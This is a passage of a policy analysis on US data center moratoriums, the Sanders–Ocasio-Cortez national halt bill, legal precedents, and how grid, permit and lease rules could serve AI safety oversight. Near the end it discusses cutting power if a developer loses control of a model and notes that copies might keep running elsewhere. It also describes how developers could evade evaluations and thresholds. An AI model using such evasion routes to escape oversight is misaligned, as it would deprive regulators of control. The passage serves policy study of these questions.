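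Officials and campaigners mostly talked about electricity. Hochul cited higher utility bills, pressure on natural resources and uncertainty for residents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hochul to sign one-year ban on data center construction* (2026). Earthjustice's statement on the New York bill, *NYS Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium*, emphasized that a quarter of New Yorkers already could not afford their energy bills. Abbott was more concerned about the grid's reliability.

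Water was the next most common concern. In Hill County, residents worried about water, electricity and noise from a proposed 300-acre development. People were also angry about losing local control, especially in rural Texas, where developers had chosen some counties partly because those counties had few restrictions. New power lines added to the opposition. Aaron Games, a cattle rancher who did not want one across his family's land, told a legislative hearing that he had always voted Republican but was about to vote for a Democrat.

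Some objections concerned AI itself. NY Renews (2026), a coalition that supports the New York bill, argued that data centers threaten jobs as well as the environment. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton, who was running for the US Senate, proposed criminal liability for data center operators whose chatbots endanger children. He also wanted to ban Chinese technology from American data centers.

In the public case for the pauses, the risk that people might lose control of advanced AI, or use it to cause a catastrophe, ranked far below all of these concerns. Officials designed their studies around the concerns people stated. New York is examining the grid, water, air quality and host communities, and Texas is asking who owns each data center but not what AI it will train. Some voters may have worried about the risks of advanced AI but talked about water or bills because county boards and utility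 regulators can act on those.

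## 2026: the proposal to slow AI by stopping construction

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced a bill that would go further than the state and local pauses by stopping data center construction nationwide. They proposed it partly because they fear that people could lose control of AI. Slowing AI is one of the bill's stated purposes, whereas zoning, water and air pollution laws constrain AI as a side effect.

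### What the bill would halt

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would bar anyone from starting or continuing to build or upgrade an AI data center until Congress passes a set of AI laws. The bill does not define upgrading. If upgrading includes replacing old chips with new ones, companies could not add computing power even inside their existing buildings.

A site counts as an AI data center if someone uses it to develop or operate AI models "at scale," which the bill also leaves undefined. Whatever its use, a site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or uses liquid cooling. Connected sites under common control count as one, so a company could not stay under the 20-megawatt threshold by dividing a campus into 19-megawatt buildings.

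Twenty megawatts can power about 6,800 Blackwell chips, enough to repeat a recent frontier training run of 10²⁶ operations in about four and a half months. Twenty kilowatts can power about ten. The bill would therefore stop almost any new site that could train a comparable model within a few months.

The bill's findings are mostly warnings from AI executives and researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity and a 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. They also quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in support of slowing down. Both had supported this only if other countries slowed down too, but the bill would halt American construction regardless of what other countries did.

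To end the halt, Congress would have to pass laws that meet these conditions and expressly terminate it:

| Subject | What the new laws must ensure |
|---|---|
| AI products | Federal review and approval before release, to ensure that products are safe and effective and do not threaten health, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity" |
| Workers | Policies to prevent job losses from AI, and a share of AI companies' wealth for the public |
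| Data centers built afterward | No increase in consumers' bills, no harm to the climate or environment, no subsidies, union jobs, and local power to approve or reject each project |

The first condition applies when a company releases a product, so it would not stop a company from training a dangerous model and using it internally. Congress could also end the halt without meeting any of the conditions, because a later statute can repeal an earlier one.

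The bill would also ban exports of chips, servers and networking equipment for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country would qualify at first, because qualifying would require laws similar to everything listed above.

The Energy Department would report every quarter on each AI data center's power, water, emissions, noise and jobs. The reports would not have to include the number of chips or the size of training runs, which a regulator would need to track frontier AI. The department could inspect sites and issue subpoenas, but the bill sets no fine for building during the halt. It also gives citizens no right to sue like the one the NAACP used under the Clean Air Act, so enforcement would depend heavily on the president's willingness to act.

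### Status after the November election

Sanders introduced the bill on March 25, and the U.S. Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee. Ocasio-Cortez introduced a version with the same main provisions in the House on June 24. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists the House bill's referral to two committees as the latest action.

Democrats won control of both chambers in November. On November 17, several House Democrats and members-elect stood outside the Capitol and called on Congress to pass the bill, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). One was Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which largely controls how bills reach the House floor. Republican Senator Josh Hawley had urged his party to pursue a data center moratorium before it lost its majority, according to Newsweek's *Who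 are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Patteson and Merino (2026) report in *Daily on Energy* that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, remains firmly opposed. His likely Democratic successor, Frank Pallone, endorsed a national moratorium in June. But a month later he told Siegel (2026), in *Pallone plots data center crackdown*, that he would first seek pollution rules, siting standards and protections for electricity customers, and keep a moratorium in reserve. Party leaders were even less supportive. Senator Chuck Schumer said in July that Democrats had not told companies to stop building data centers.

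Even a Democratic Congress would probably need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster and a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto by President Trump, whose administration promotes data centers. A national halt before 2029 is therefore unlikely, though the threat of one could help Pallone win narrower rules.

### The case on safety grounds

The sponsors, Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, mainly want more time for Congress, which they argue has fallen far behind the technology. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's Senate office, describes the bill as a way "to give democracy a chance to catch up." The halt would also give companies a reason to accept regulation, because they could not resume building until Congress acted.

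A data center is also much easier to regulate than software. Epoch AI can identify large campuses from satellite images, and an inspector can see whether construction is under way. To check whether a training run had passed 10²⁶ operations, an inspector would need the developer's records or monitoring equipment on the chips.

A national halt would prevent developers from avoiding local halts by moving elsewhere in the country. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* notes that developers sometimes respond to opposition by moving to a neighboring district with weaker protections, and cites the project that moved from Memphis across the state line.

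The political argument for stopping construction is that people who worry mainly about advanced AI are few and could gain many allies by joining local campaigns against data centers. About 200 people attended a March 2026 AI safety protest in San Francisco that Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* calls the largest of its kind in US history. By contrast, hundreds came to a single planning meeting about a data center in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 residents. More than 100 spoke against the project, and the developer later withdrew it. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) describes such campaigns as the diverse, nonpartisan working-class movement that the left has long wanted.

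Support has grown quickly. The environmental group Food & Water Watch first called for a national moratorium in October 2025. Its policy director told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most people dismissed the idea at the time. Thirteen months later, the group hosted the members of Congress who were asking for a moratorium.

### Ordinary cloud sites

Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge argues in Asterisk that the bill's definition is too broad, because ordinary cloud and business data centers can also exceed 20 megawatts and supply 20 kilowatts to a rack. The bill's text supports this criticism, since under a literal reading a large site would meet the equipment test if it could power just one such rack. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned that a moratorium would limit internet capacity and slow critical services, according to the Washington Examiner's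 *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

A narrower definition would be easier to evade. The same chips can be used to train a model, answer users' questions or run a bank's fraud detection, so a company could open a "cloud" site and start training there the next month. Under a test based on equipment, nobody has to prove what the chips are doing.

Congress could keep that advantage and spare many ordinary sites by raising the thresholds. Nvidia's standard Blackwell rack holds 72 chips and needs well over 100 kilowatts. A test requiring both 80 kilowatts per rack and 100 megawatts per site would still cover all five leading campuses if they were new. A developer could stay below the rack threshold by spreading its chips over more racks, but the longer connections between them would slow training. Congress would also have to narrow the test based on use,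 because serving a popular chatbot presumably counts as operating AI "at scale."

### The chips companies already have

A halt on construction would leave existing clusters running. In 100 days, a one-gigawatt site can perform about 37 times as many operations as a recent frontier run requires. If runs doubled in size every seven months, as the record capacity of a single AI site has, they would take about three years to grow 37-fold. A developer with such a site could therefore, in principle, keep training larger models well into a halt.

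In practice the shortage would come sooner, because developers also use these sites for experiments and for serving customers. They could delay it by moving chips from serving customers to training. Suppose a developer uses half its chips to serve customers, 40 percent for research and 10 percent for final training runs. Moving half the serving chips to final runs would give those runs 35 percent of the total, or 3.5 times as many chips. That would make up for about a year of growth at the recent pace.

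Moving chips away from customers would delay the effect of a halt but not prevent it. The developer could do this only a few times before it had no customers left, and each time it would lose revenue that pays for research. A halt would also make computing scarce and raise its price, so selling it would become more attractive.

The effect would then grow quickly. If the largest site's capacity had otherwise kept doubling every seven months, after one year it would be about 30 percent of what it would have been without the halt, and after two years about 9 percent. These figures assume that companies could not install newer chips in existing buildings, which depends on what counts as "upgrading."

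Companies that own large clusters would also gain an advantage, because a start-up could not build its own campus and would have to rent from the owners of existing ones. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* argues from the left that a moratorium would probably worsen the concentration of wealth that its supporters want to prevent.

### Cheaper methods

Developers who cannot get more chips have a stronger reason to make better use of those they have. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence (AI that could outcompete humanity), expect companies to put the money into better algorithms instead. They cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that may have cost about $43,000 to train originally. Training an equivalent model now costs about $73.

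Epoch AI gave an even larger figure in September 2026, estimating that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. This estimate measures the cost of using a model to get a fixed score. It is weak evidence of the cost of training the first model to reach a new score, so it doesn't show that a developer will soon need a thirteenth of the hardware. The cost of use also falls when chips get cheaper or when a developer trains a small model on a large one's answers, but someone has to train the large model first, usually on a very large cluster.

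Ostrovsky found that the power needed for a frontier run has roughly doubled every year, during a period when old capabilities were rapidly becoming cheaper. Developers spent the savings on larger runs. The 13-fold figure is therefore good evidence that a halt would not keep existing capabilities scarce, but weak evidence that developers could reach new ones without more hardware.

The GPT-2 figures are closer to what a halt would affect, because they measure training. A 590-fold fall over about seven years is roughly 2.5-fold a year. Some of it came from better and cheaper chips, and progress on a small old model may not match progress at the frontier. Taken at face value, it allows a rough comparison:

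| | Hardware at the record site | Training efficiency | Combined | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pace | 3.3-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year | 8.2-fold a year | 4 months |
| Complete halt on new hardware | No growth | 2.5-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year | 9 months |

On these assumptions, a complete halt would slow the growth of effective computing power by a little more than half. Scarcity might make researchers more inventive, which would reduce the slowdown. But researchers need chips to test new methods, so a fixed supply would probably also slow the discovery of better methods.

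### Building abroad

Singapore's pause helped Johor grow, and critics expect a halt in the United States to push construction abroad on a larger scale. Purser notes that Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, and that Saudi Arabia has earmarked $40 billion for AI. OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt data center in the United Arab Emirates in 2025. Purser adds that the United States would lose the leverage of having the data centers on its own territory.

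But other countries could not quickly replace American construction. In the forecast Purser cites, data center capacity in the Middle East grows from 1 gigawatt to 3.3 gigawatts in five years. That is about a sixth of the total power of the 99 large AI sites in Epoch AI's inventory.

The sponsors included the export ban to address displacement, and it would be powerful at first because American companies design most of the leading AI chips. Its weakness is that it sets so many conditions that a country with strict safety testing could still lose access to chips because it lacked comparable rules on union labor or data center subsidies. Purser would rather use this leverage to negotiate on AI safety alone, and warns that long bans encourage countries such as China to develop their own chips.

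In *Press Play To Continue*, the policy writer Anton Leicht doubts that the ban would survive negotiations in Congress. Safety advocates have less influence than groups concerned about jobs or the environment, so lawmakers might pass the domestic halt and drop the export rules. Leicht considers this the worst result for someone worried about catastrophic risk, because chips, money and researchers would move to countries where American voters have no say. A treaty could prevent that, but negotiating one would take much longer than passing a domestic bill.

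ControlAI objects for a similar reason and describes a halt by the United States alone as "unilateral disarmament." Leahy and Alfour see no reason why China would stop in response. The United States could probably stay ahead for some time on its existing clusters, but each year of a halt would reduce its lead, and the bill does not provide for lifting the halt if a rival catches up.

### A surge when the halt ends

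According to Leicht, developers now use new methods about as soon as they have enough hardware to run them. The limited supply of hardware slows progress and gives people time to find problems with one generation of models before the next arrives. A halt could shorten that time if companies stockpiled chips and used them all at once when it ended. At the recent pace, the record site would grow about elevenfold in two years. If that growth came within a few months, developers could skip several intermediate steps, and safety researchers would have little time to study much more capable models.

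Storing the servers and networking for one gigawatt of IT power through a two-year halt would cost more than $10 billion, because at the costs given earlier they lose about $5.2 billion in value each year. The chips would also be two generations behind by the end. Most companies would probably cancel orders instead. With exports banned as well, chipmakers would have few other large customers, so they would cut production and would need time to expand it again.

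Companies could prepare in cheaper ways. The bill would not stop them from buying land, designing buildings or ordering transformers, and a power company could build a gas plant or a transmission line nearby. A two-year halt might therefore let many projects secure their power, which is often the slowest step. Construction would still take time, so the surge would probably happen, but more slowly than the objection implies.

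Congress could reduce it further by capping how much capacity companies may add each year after the halt, but the bill contains no such caps.

### Whether the coalition helps AI safety

Many opponents of data centers are most concerned about water, which Understanding AI considers a greatly exaggerated problem. Almost two-thirds of the speakers in Howell Township mentioned water. Data centers can strain a local supply, but their share of national use is small. If AI safety becomes associated with easily rebutted claims, lawmakers may more readily dismiss the stronger arguments. Sanders opened a February statement with land, water and electricity, then turned to jobs and finally to loss of control (Sanders's Senate office's *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*).

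The groups do not always trust each other either. The labor writer Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that Sanders's talk of existential risk had alienated some people on the labor left, who think companies exaggerate how fast AI is improving. A programmer worried about existential risk left a joint protest in Britain complaining that most of the speeches were "frankly dumb."

Leicht predicted in the spring that moderates would distance themselves from the bill, and Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the idea within hours of the bill's introduction. Since then, Pallone has endorsed a moratorium and Hawley has called for one, so the idea has spread further than Leicht expected.

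Leicht's other prediction, that catastrophic risk would drop out as the coalition grew, has held up better. Pallone first wants protections covering pollution, siting and electricity bills. At the November press conference, Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine talked about energy prices, the grid, and dirty air and water. If Democrats trade the moratorium for a compromise on those subjects, the review of AI products could be dropped along with the halt.

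A reader of Purser's article offered a reasonable defense of the coalition, arguing that people who care about water or jobs may listen to a warning about advanced AI if it comes from someone who also takes their concerns seriously. This effect would take years to show up in legislation, so the 2026 evidence does not rule it out.

### Oversight instead of a halt

Several critics accept that AI needs more oversight but would regulate the models directly. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2026) argues in *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up* that a bill sincerely aimed at safety would focus on model evaluations, transparency and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Purser proposes a stronger AI Safety Institute with the power to require evaluations, and legal protection for employees who report dangers. Leicht would begin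 with safety reporting and whistleblower protections, build a supervised market for independent auditors, and use the auditors' findings to decide on further rules.

Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) focuses more on the data centers themselves. It recommends audits or public reporting on their local effects, and argues that a pause is useful only if officials use the time to gather information and work with residents.

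These proposals would cost far less than a national halt and could apply to models trained on existing chips. But they give companies no strong reason to support legislation quickly, and none of them would limit computing power while Congress deliberated. A supporter of the bill could accept every item on Purser's list and still want the halt first. The better order depends on how soon dangerous systems might arrive. If they are many years away, Leicht's gradual approach has time to work. If they could arrive within two or three years, a delay becomes more valuable, but much of the hardware needed to build them may already be running.

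AI safety organizations have not united behind the bill. Some organizers of the San Francisco protest were delighted to have Sanders on their side, although they had asked companies to pause if all their competitors did. The bill's findings quote a call by Hinton and fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio for a prohibition on superintelligence, but that is not an endorsement of a construction ban. ControlAI opposes the construction ban outright. Leahy and Alfour want an international agreement that prohibits superintelligence, takes effect once enough countries have joined, and lets each of them verify that the others comply.

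## Whether the law lets these rules serve AI safety

Congress could halt data centers and give AI risk as the reason, as the Sanders bill would. A state, utility or permitting agency has narrower powers. American states faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1970s, when they controlled land and electricity but federal law reserved radiation safety to a national regulator. Some states blocked nuclear projects anyway, and the lawsuits that followed are the closest US guide to using a power, permit or water rule against AI risk. No court is known to have applied those decisions to AI, so extending them from reactors to data centers is an inference.

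### The nuclear halt that California justified on cost

In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a working method for permanently disposing of their waste. Two utilities sued, arguing that federal law preempted the ban. The US Supreme Court upheld the ban in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983).

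The result depended on California's purpose. Storage pools at existing reactors were filling up, and a full pool could force a reactor to shut down, which made nuclear power an uncertain investment. A legislative committee had called the problem "largely economic." The law also required only that an approved disposal method exist, and left the method's safety to federal officials.

The justices declined to search for a hidden motive. The utilities pointed to a 1976 ballot measure, which voters rejected, that proposed a similar halt and cited harm to people and land. The Court answered that legislators vote for the same law for different reasons. It added that looking for a motive would be pointless because California could have stopped the plants one at a time by finding each uneconomic.

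The Court said that a halt based on safety would have been invalid because the federal government had taken over the whole field of nuclear safety. It also said that a state could not regulate how a plant was built or run, whatever its reason. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by John Paul Stevens, disagreed about the safety-based halt. He thought states should be free to weigh the danger themselves because the federal regulator judged whether a plant could run safely but never compared nuclear power with a state's other choices. In *California need not go nuclear*, Tarlock approved of the result but criticized the Court for giving little useful guidance on when federal law displaces state law.

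No federal statute reserves AI safety to a federal agency. This implies that a state legislature could pause data centers today and openly cite the risk of losing control of AI. If Congress passed such a statute, the state would need another reason, such as the cost of new power lines, and could not regulate training itself.

A state could easily find an economic reason for a pause, but the pause would then depend on that reason. New York could hardly defend a pause based on electricity bills once developers paid for their own power plants, however dangerous their models had become. A pause adopted for economic reasons can also last far longer than anyone planned. California's law halted new nuclear plants until there was a way to dispose of their waste, and fifty years later the United States still has no permanent site for it.

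### How far courts look into motive

Virginia bans uranium mining. A company that wanted to mine there argued that the state had banned it out of fear of radiation from milling the ore and storing the waste. Federal law regulates milling and storage but not mining on private land. In *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), the US Supreme Court upheld the ban six to three, but no opinion had a majority.

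Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for three justices, held that such cases generally depend on "what the State did, not why it did it." In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, he warned that examining motives would encourage legislators to hide their reasons and could lead judges to uphold a law in one state and strike down an identical one in another. But he accepted that courts may examine a state's purpose when its law comes close to a core federal power, as California's did.

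Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and two others agreed on the result but thought most of this discussion unnecessary, because federal law did not regulate mining. Chief Justice John Roberts and two others dissented, arguing that a state should not be able to use its power over one activity to indirectly control another that federal law reserves to the federal government. Hammond (2019) concluded in *Virginia's Moratorium on Uranium Mining Is Not Pre-empted* that it was still unclear what role a state's purpose should play.

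Suppose Congress regulated the training of models but left buildings and local power supply to the states. A state pause on data center construction would then resemble Virginia's mining ban, since a data center is to a training run roughly what the mine was to the mill. The pause would probably survive a preemption challenge, even if lawmakers had talked about AI risk. A state cap on training operations would be much closer to the field Congress regulates, and judges might well ask why the state had adopted it.

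### Environmental review and unrealized risk

In 1979 an accident damaged one of two reactors at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. Before allowing the other to restart, the federal regulator considered effects such as fog from the cooling towers and warm water in the river. It refused to consider whether fear of another accident would harm residents' psychological health. A local group argued that NEPA required it to.

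In *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that NEPA covers an effect only if it has a reasonably close causal connection to a change in the physical environment. Nearby residents' distress did not qualify because it would come from the risk of a nuclear accident, and a risk is "by definition, unrealized in the physical world." The seriousness of the harm made no difference. If strict federal rules forced hospitals to close, for example, patients might die, but their deaths would not be environmental effects.

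In a footnote, the Court left room for a different result by calling the damage from an actual accident "an entirely different case." The regulator had studied several possible accidents.

By inference, an agency reviewing a data center need not consider neighbors' fear of AI. The footnote probably wouldn't help the neighbors much, because a reactor accident spreads radiation from the plant under review, while an AI catastrophe would usually require someone to train a model and then release or use it, perhaps in another country. After *Seven County*, the 2025 decision that narrowed these reviews, an agency could treat those later events as separate from the data center. State reviews can be broader, but New York's law also defines the environment mainly in physical terms.

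Applied to particular rules, the three cases and the ordinary limits on agencies suggest these results:

| Decision | If the reason is electricity, pollution or water | If the reason is AI risk (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| A utility commission refuses a grid connection | Probably valid if the facts on supply or cost support it | Probably beyond its powers |
| An air agency refuses a permit | Valid if the plant would break pollution limits | Probably invalid, because a turbine pollutes the same amount whatever the chips compute |
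| A water agency refuses a right | Valid if other users would lose water | Uncertain where the agency may weigh the public interest; probably invalid elsewhere |
| A state legislature orders any of these refusals | Probably valid | Probably valid today, but at risk if Congress reserves AI safety |

### Limits on agencies, utilities and counties

An agency can act only for the purposes in its statute, even if nobody else regulates the subject. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), the Supreme Court held that FERC's predecessor could not use its duty to serve the "public interest" to ban job discrimination by utilities, although it could keep the costs of illegal discrimination out of customers' rates. AI risk has even less to do with the price of electricity than a utility's hiring does, so FERC would probably need a new statute to consider it.

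Utilities must also serve customers without undue discrimination, although the Conifex ruling in British Columbia allowed different treatment for customers who affect the system differently. On that reasoning, a utility could require batteries for large synchronized training runs because their demand swings sharply, but it could not single out a run because the model is dangerous.

States also have no authority over interstate transmission. A state could probably set zoning or retail electricity rules for frontier training sites, but ordering PJM to refuse those sites would intrude on FERC's authority.

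The Constitution's Commerce Clause prevents states from favoring their own businesses over those of other states or excessively burdening interstate trade. A rule that treats all large data centers in the state alike should usually survive a legal challenge. Copying British Columbia's preference for applicants with less foreign control would be risky for a US state if its version favored local companies over those from other states. A rule covering models trained outside the state would also be easier to challenge.

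Local limits on data centers may come too late to apply to projects already approved. *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026) reports that voters favored limits in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on November 3, 2026. In Trenton, Ohio, about 80 percent voted to ban data centers above 25 megawatts. Nine days later the developer Prologis sued, arguing that the ban could not lawfully apply to a 250-megawatt project the city had already approved.

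Other developers claim that local officials exceeded their authority or violated constitutional rights to due process and equal protection, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*. But Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* reports that a federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a challenge to one moratorium, partly because the developer was inconsistent about which property right it was asserting. The developer may try again. The Trenton case suggests that officials should set AI safety terms before granting approvals, because a developer that has already spent money under a valid permit may be able to keep its old terms.

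If a county demands land or money as a condition of a permit, the demand must also be linked to the project's effects. The county could charge a developer for damage that the project's trucks will do to a road. Requiring a payment into a national fund for testing AI models would be much harder to defend.

### Federal action against state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to create a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. According to Baker Botts' *March 2026 federal deadlines that will reshape the AI regulatory landscape*, the task force could argue, among other things, that state laws burden interstate commerce or conflict with federal regulations.

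An executive order cannot itself override a state statute. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override parts of state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission lacked that power. xAI and the Justice Department had also sued over the Colorado law, but the state replaced it with a weaker version before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Federal pressure may therefore change state laws even when its legal basis is doubtful.

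State data center rules have had more protection from federal override than state AI laws. Trump's order called for a federal statute to override conflicting state AI laws, but proposed exempting state rules on "AI compute and data center infrastructure," according to Mondaq's *Executive order on AI policy sets up likely litigations*. The Next Web (2026) reported that the White House strongly opposed a Republican state lawmaker's bill for companies that train models with at least 10²⁶ operations. If a state adds model evaluations to a data center permit, it could turn a protected infrastructure rule into an AI law that the task force would challenge.

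The administration has also relied on states' authority over permits. In June 2026 it defended xAI's turbines partly by arguing that Mississippi, not the federal government, decides whether they need a permit (Daly and Condon, 2026, *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit*). That argument would make it harder for the administration to object if a stricter state refused a permit.

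Congress could change all of this. An early House draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording would probably have blocked state limits on training runs but not general limits on large electricity users.

The later FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would bar states from adding certain duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but preserve generally applicable laws. In November one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep rules that are more protective than the federal ones. If Congress accepts that change, a state could still require stronger evaluations in a permit or lease.

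### What European privacy regulators may consider

A European privacy regulator must base its orders on the GDPR. Courts can overturn a decision that a public body took mainly for a purpose outside its powers. A regulator therefore could not invent a privacy problem to stop a model it considered dangerous for other reasons. Governments could not order it to do so either, because the GDPR requires these regulators to be independent.

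The GDPR protects people's "rights and freedoms," not only their privacy. Before using personal data in a way likely to create a high risk for people, a company must assess the possible harm, including physical injury, discrimination and financial loss. If it cannot reduce a high risk enough, it must consult the regulator before starting. The regulator normally has eight weeks to respond and can take six more in complex cases. A company can avoid this delay by concluding that its safeguards are sufficient, although the regulator may later disagree.

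Under privacy law, the harm must come from the use of personal data. A regulator could reasonably worry that a model will help someone stalk a person whose address it learned in training. The regulator would have much less basis for acting against a model that helps users make a biological weapon, because that ability comes mostly from scientific texts. Removing every name from those texts could satisfy the regulator without making the model any less dangerous.

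Regulators can consider laws they do not enforce. In the 2023 Meta case on sensitive data, the European Court of Justice allowed Germany's competition authority to consider GDPR violations when deciding whether Meta had abused its market power, as long as it cooperated with the privacy regulators. By analogy, a privacy regulator could probably consider a developer's failure to meet AI safety duties when weighing the risks of the developer's data use. But it could not enforce those duties itself. The European Commission enforces them for the most capable general-purpose models.

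### Asking who will use the power

Texas asks who owns each data center that wants to connect to the grid. A utility commission could also ask how many chips the site will have, who will use them, and whether fast fiber will connect the site to others. It could justify most of these questions on electrical grounds, because sudden swings in a training run's demand can disturb the grid.

The answers would put an upper limit on what a site could train. Proposals for regulating AI often use a cluster capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second as a threshold, according to Al Ramiah and colleagues. For the Blackwell chips described earlier, that works out to:

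10²⁰ ÷ (5 × 10¹⁵) = 20,000 chips

20,000 chips × 2.94 kW ≈ 59 MW

A cluster of that size would fall under the connection rules that FERC suggested, which start at 50 megawatts, but not under the Texas rules, which start at 75 megawatts. As newer chips perform more operations per watt, a cluster with the same computing capacity could fall below FERC's threshold too. The power estimate assumes 8-bit arithmetic. With 16-bit arithmetic, the cluster would need about 118 megawatts, which is above both thresholds.

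Meter readings could add some evidence, because a long training run tends to draw steady power day and night, while the power used to serve chatbot users rises and falls with the time of day. But a company can smooth its power use with batteries or give idle chips other work. Neither the application nor the meter readings would show what the model can do. Utility engineers are not trained to judge that, so the commission would have to share the information with an agency that tests models, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

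A developer could name a subsidiary as the user or change tenants after connecting. Requiring annual updates and the name of the company that ultimately controls the computing would make this harder. A developer could also spread a training run over several smaller sites or generate its own power, and a rule limited to grid connections would cover neither.

Disclosure might attract support from people with no interest in AI risk. Brookings notes that estimates of data centers' local effects vary widely because companies keep the relevant data private.

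### Safety terms in leases and power allocations

A government can ask more of data center developers when it owns the land or when there is too little electricity for everyone who wants it. President Biden tried this with federal land in Executive Order 14141, and Singapore and British Columbia have made data centers compete for scarce electricity. A legislature could add AI safety to the criteria for such a competition, or require every applicant to meet a minimum safety standard.

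Land and energy officials could not judge whether a developer's safety plan was good, but they could check whether the developer had signed an agreement with an approved outside evaluator. The agreement could require notice before any training run above a set size, protection of the model's parameters against theft, and access to the model for testing. Such an agreement would reveal far more about a run than electricity data could.

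The terms could cover every model a tenant trains above the threshold, even those it trains elsewhere, so that it can't avoid them by moving its training. The federal government could probably write that into a lease. A state would face a greater risk of a challenge over interstate commerce, although courts give states more freedom when they act as a landlord or seller than when they regulate.

The lease would also need a penalty that officials were willing to use. Cutting the power to a site with one gigawatt of IT capacity would cost its owner about $14 million a day in depreciation on servers and networking. Officials might hesitate to do that over a late evaluation, especially if several companies shared the site. A fixed payment for each violation, backed by a deposit, would be easier to enforce. The lease could also let the evaluator sue for access, so that enforcement did not depend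 entirely on the government in office.

### Faster permits in exchange for outside evaluation

President Trump's Executive Order 14318 offers large data centers faster permits without requiring AI safety measures in return. Congress or the president could reserve faster permits for developers that agree to security standards and outside evaluation.

Delay is expensive enough for the offer to work. If servers for one gigawatt of IT power sit idle, each week costs about $100 million in depreciation, probably far more than a series of evaluations would cost. The permitting agency would set the schedule, but a specialist body would have to define the standards and verify compliance.

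An agency may assign more staff to an application but may not skip the analysis or public comment that a statute requires. It should not deliberately slow other applications to make an offer of faster permits more attractive, because those applicants could sue over the delay. Faster federal permits would be of little use to a company that needs only a state air permit.

An agency also issues permits long before there is a model to evaluate, and it would lose most of its leverage once construction began. The developer would therefore have to sign a separate contract enforceable for years. If a data center company applied for the permit, the contract would also have to bind the AI developer renting the chips.

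Evaluation under such a contract would reveal the model's abilities after training, or during it if the contract allowed, but not necessarily the size of the training run or the data used. A developer could evade the contract by submitting one version of a model for testing and releasing another, unless the contract covered later versions.

### Cutting power in an emergency

Texas requires large new data centers to have equipment that lets the utility disconnect them, and FERC has suggested remote disconnection elsewhere. A government might want to use the same equipment if a developer lost control of a model during training. The existing rules allow disconnection to protect the grid, so using it in an AI emergency would almost certainly require a new statute.

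The statute would have to name an official who could declare such an emergency, because a grid operator would see only a customer using electricity and cannot tell whether a model is behaving dangerously. Electricity data also would not show whether a cut had come in time.

Cutting the grid supply might not stop the chips, because backup generators are designed to take over when the grid fails, and a site with its own gas plant may barely be affected. An emergency order meant to stop training would also have to cover generators, batteries and fuel.

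Even a complete loss of power would usually only interrupt a training run, because the developer could resume from saved progress there or at another site. If the danger came from a finished model, cutting power to one site might not stop it, because copies might be running elsewhere. The cut could also shut down services that hospitals or banks run on nearby servers, and disconnecting a gigawatt of demand at once could destabilize the grid. A gradual shutdown within SPP's limit would take most of an hour.

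A power cut would be most useful if the developer refused an order to stop or could no longer control its own computers. Otherwise, its staff could pause the training run faster.

### The four bodies of law and five uses

The table covers existing rules and the designs above. The entries on safety terms are inferences.

| | Detect | Delay | Relocate | Attach terms | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
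| Power | Good for the size and ownership of large sites on the grid | Strong for new sites | Often moves projects to another grid or to on-site generation | Electrical terms are common; safety terms usually need a new law or a public seller | Can stop computing at one site if it has no other power |
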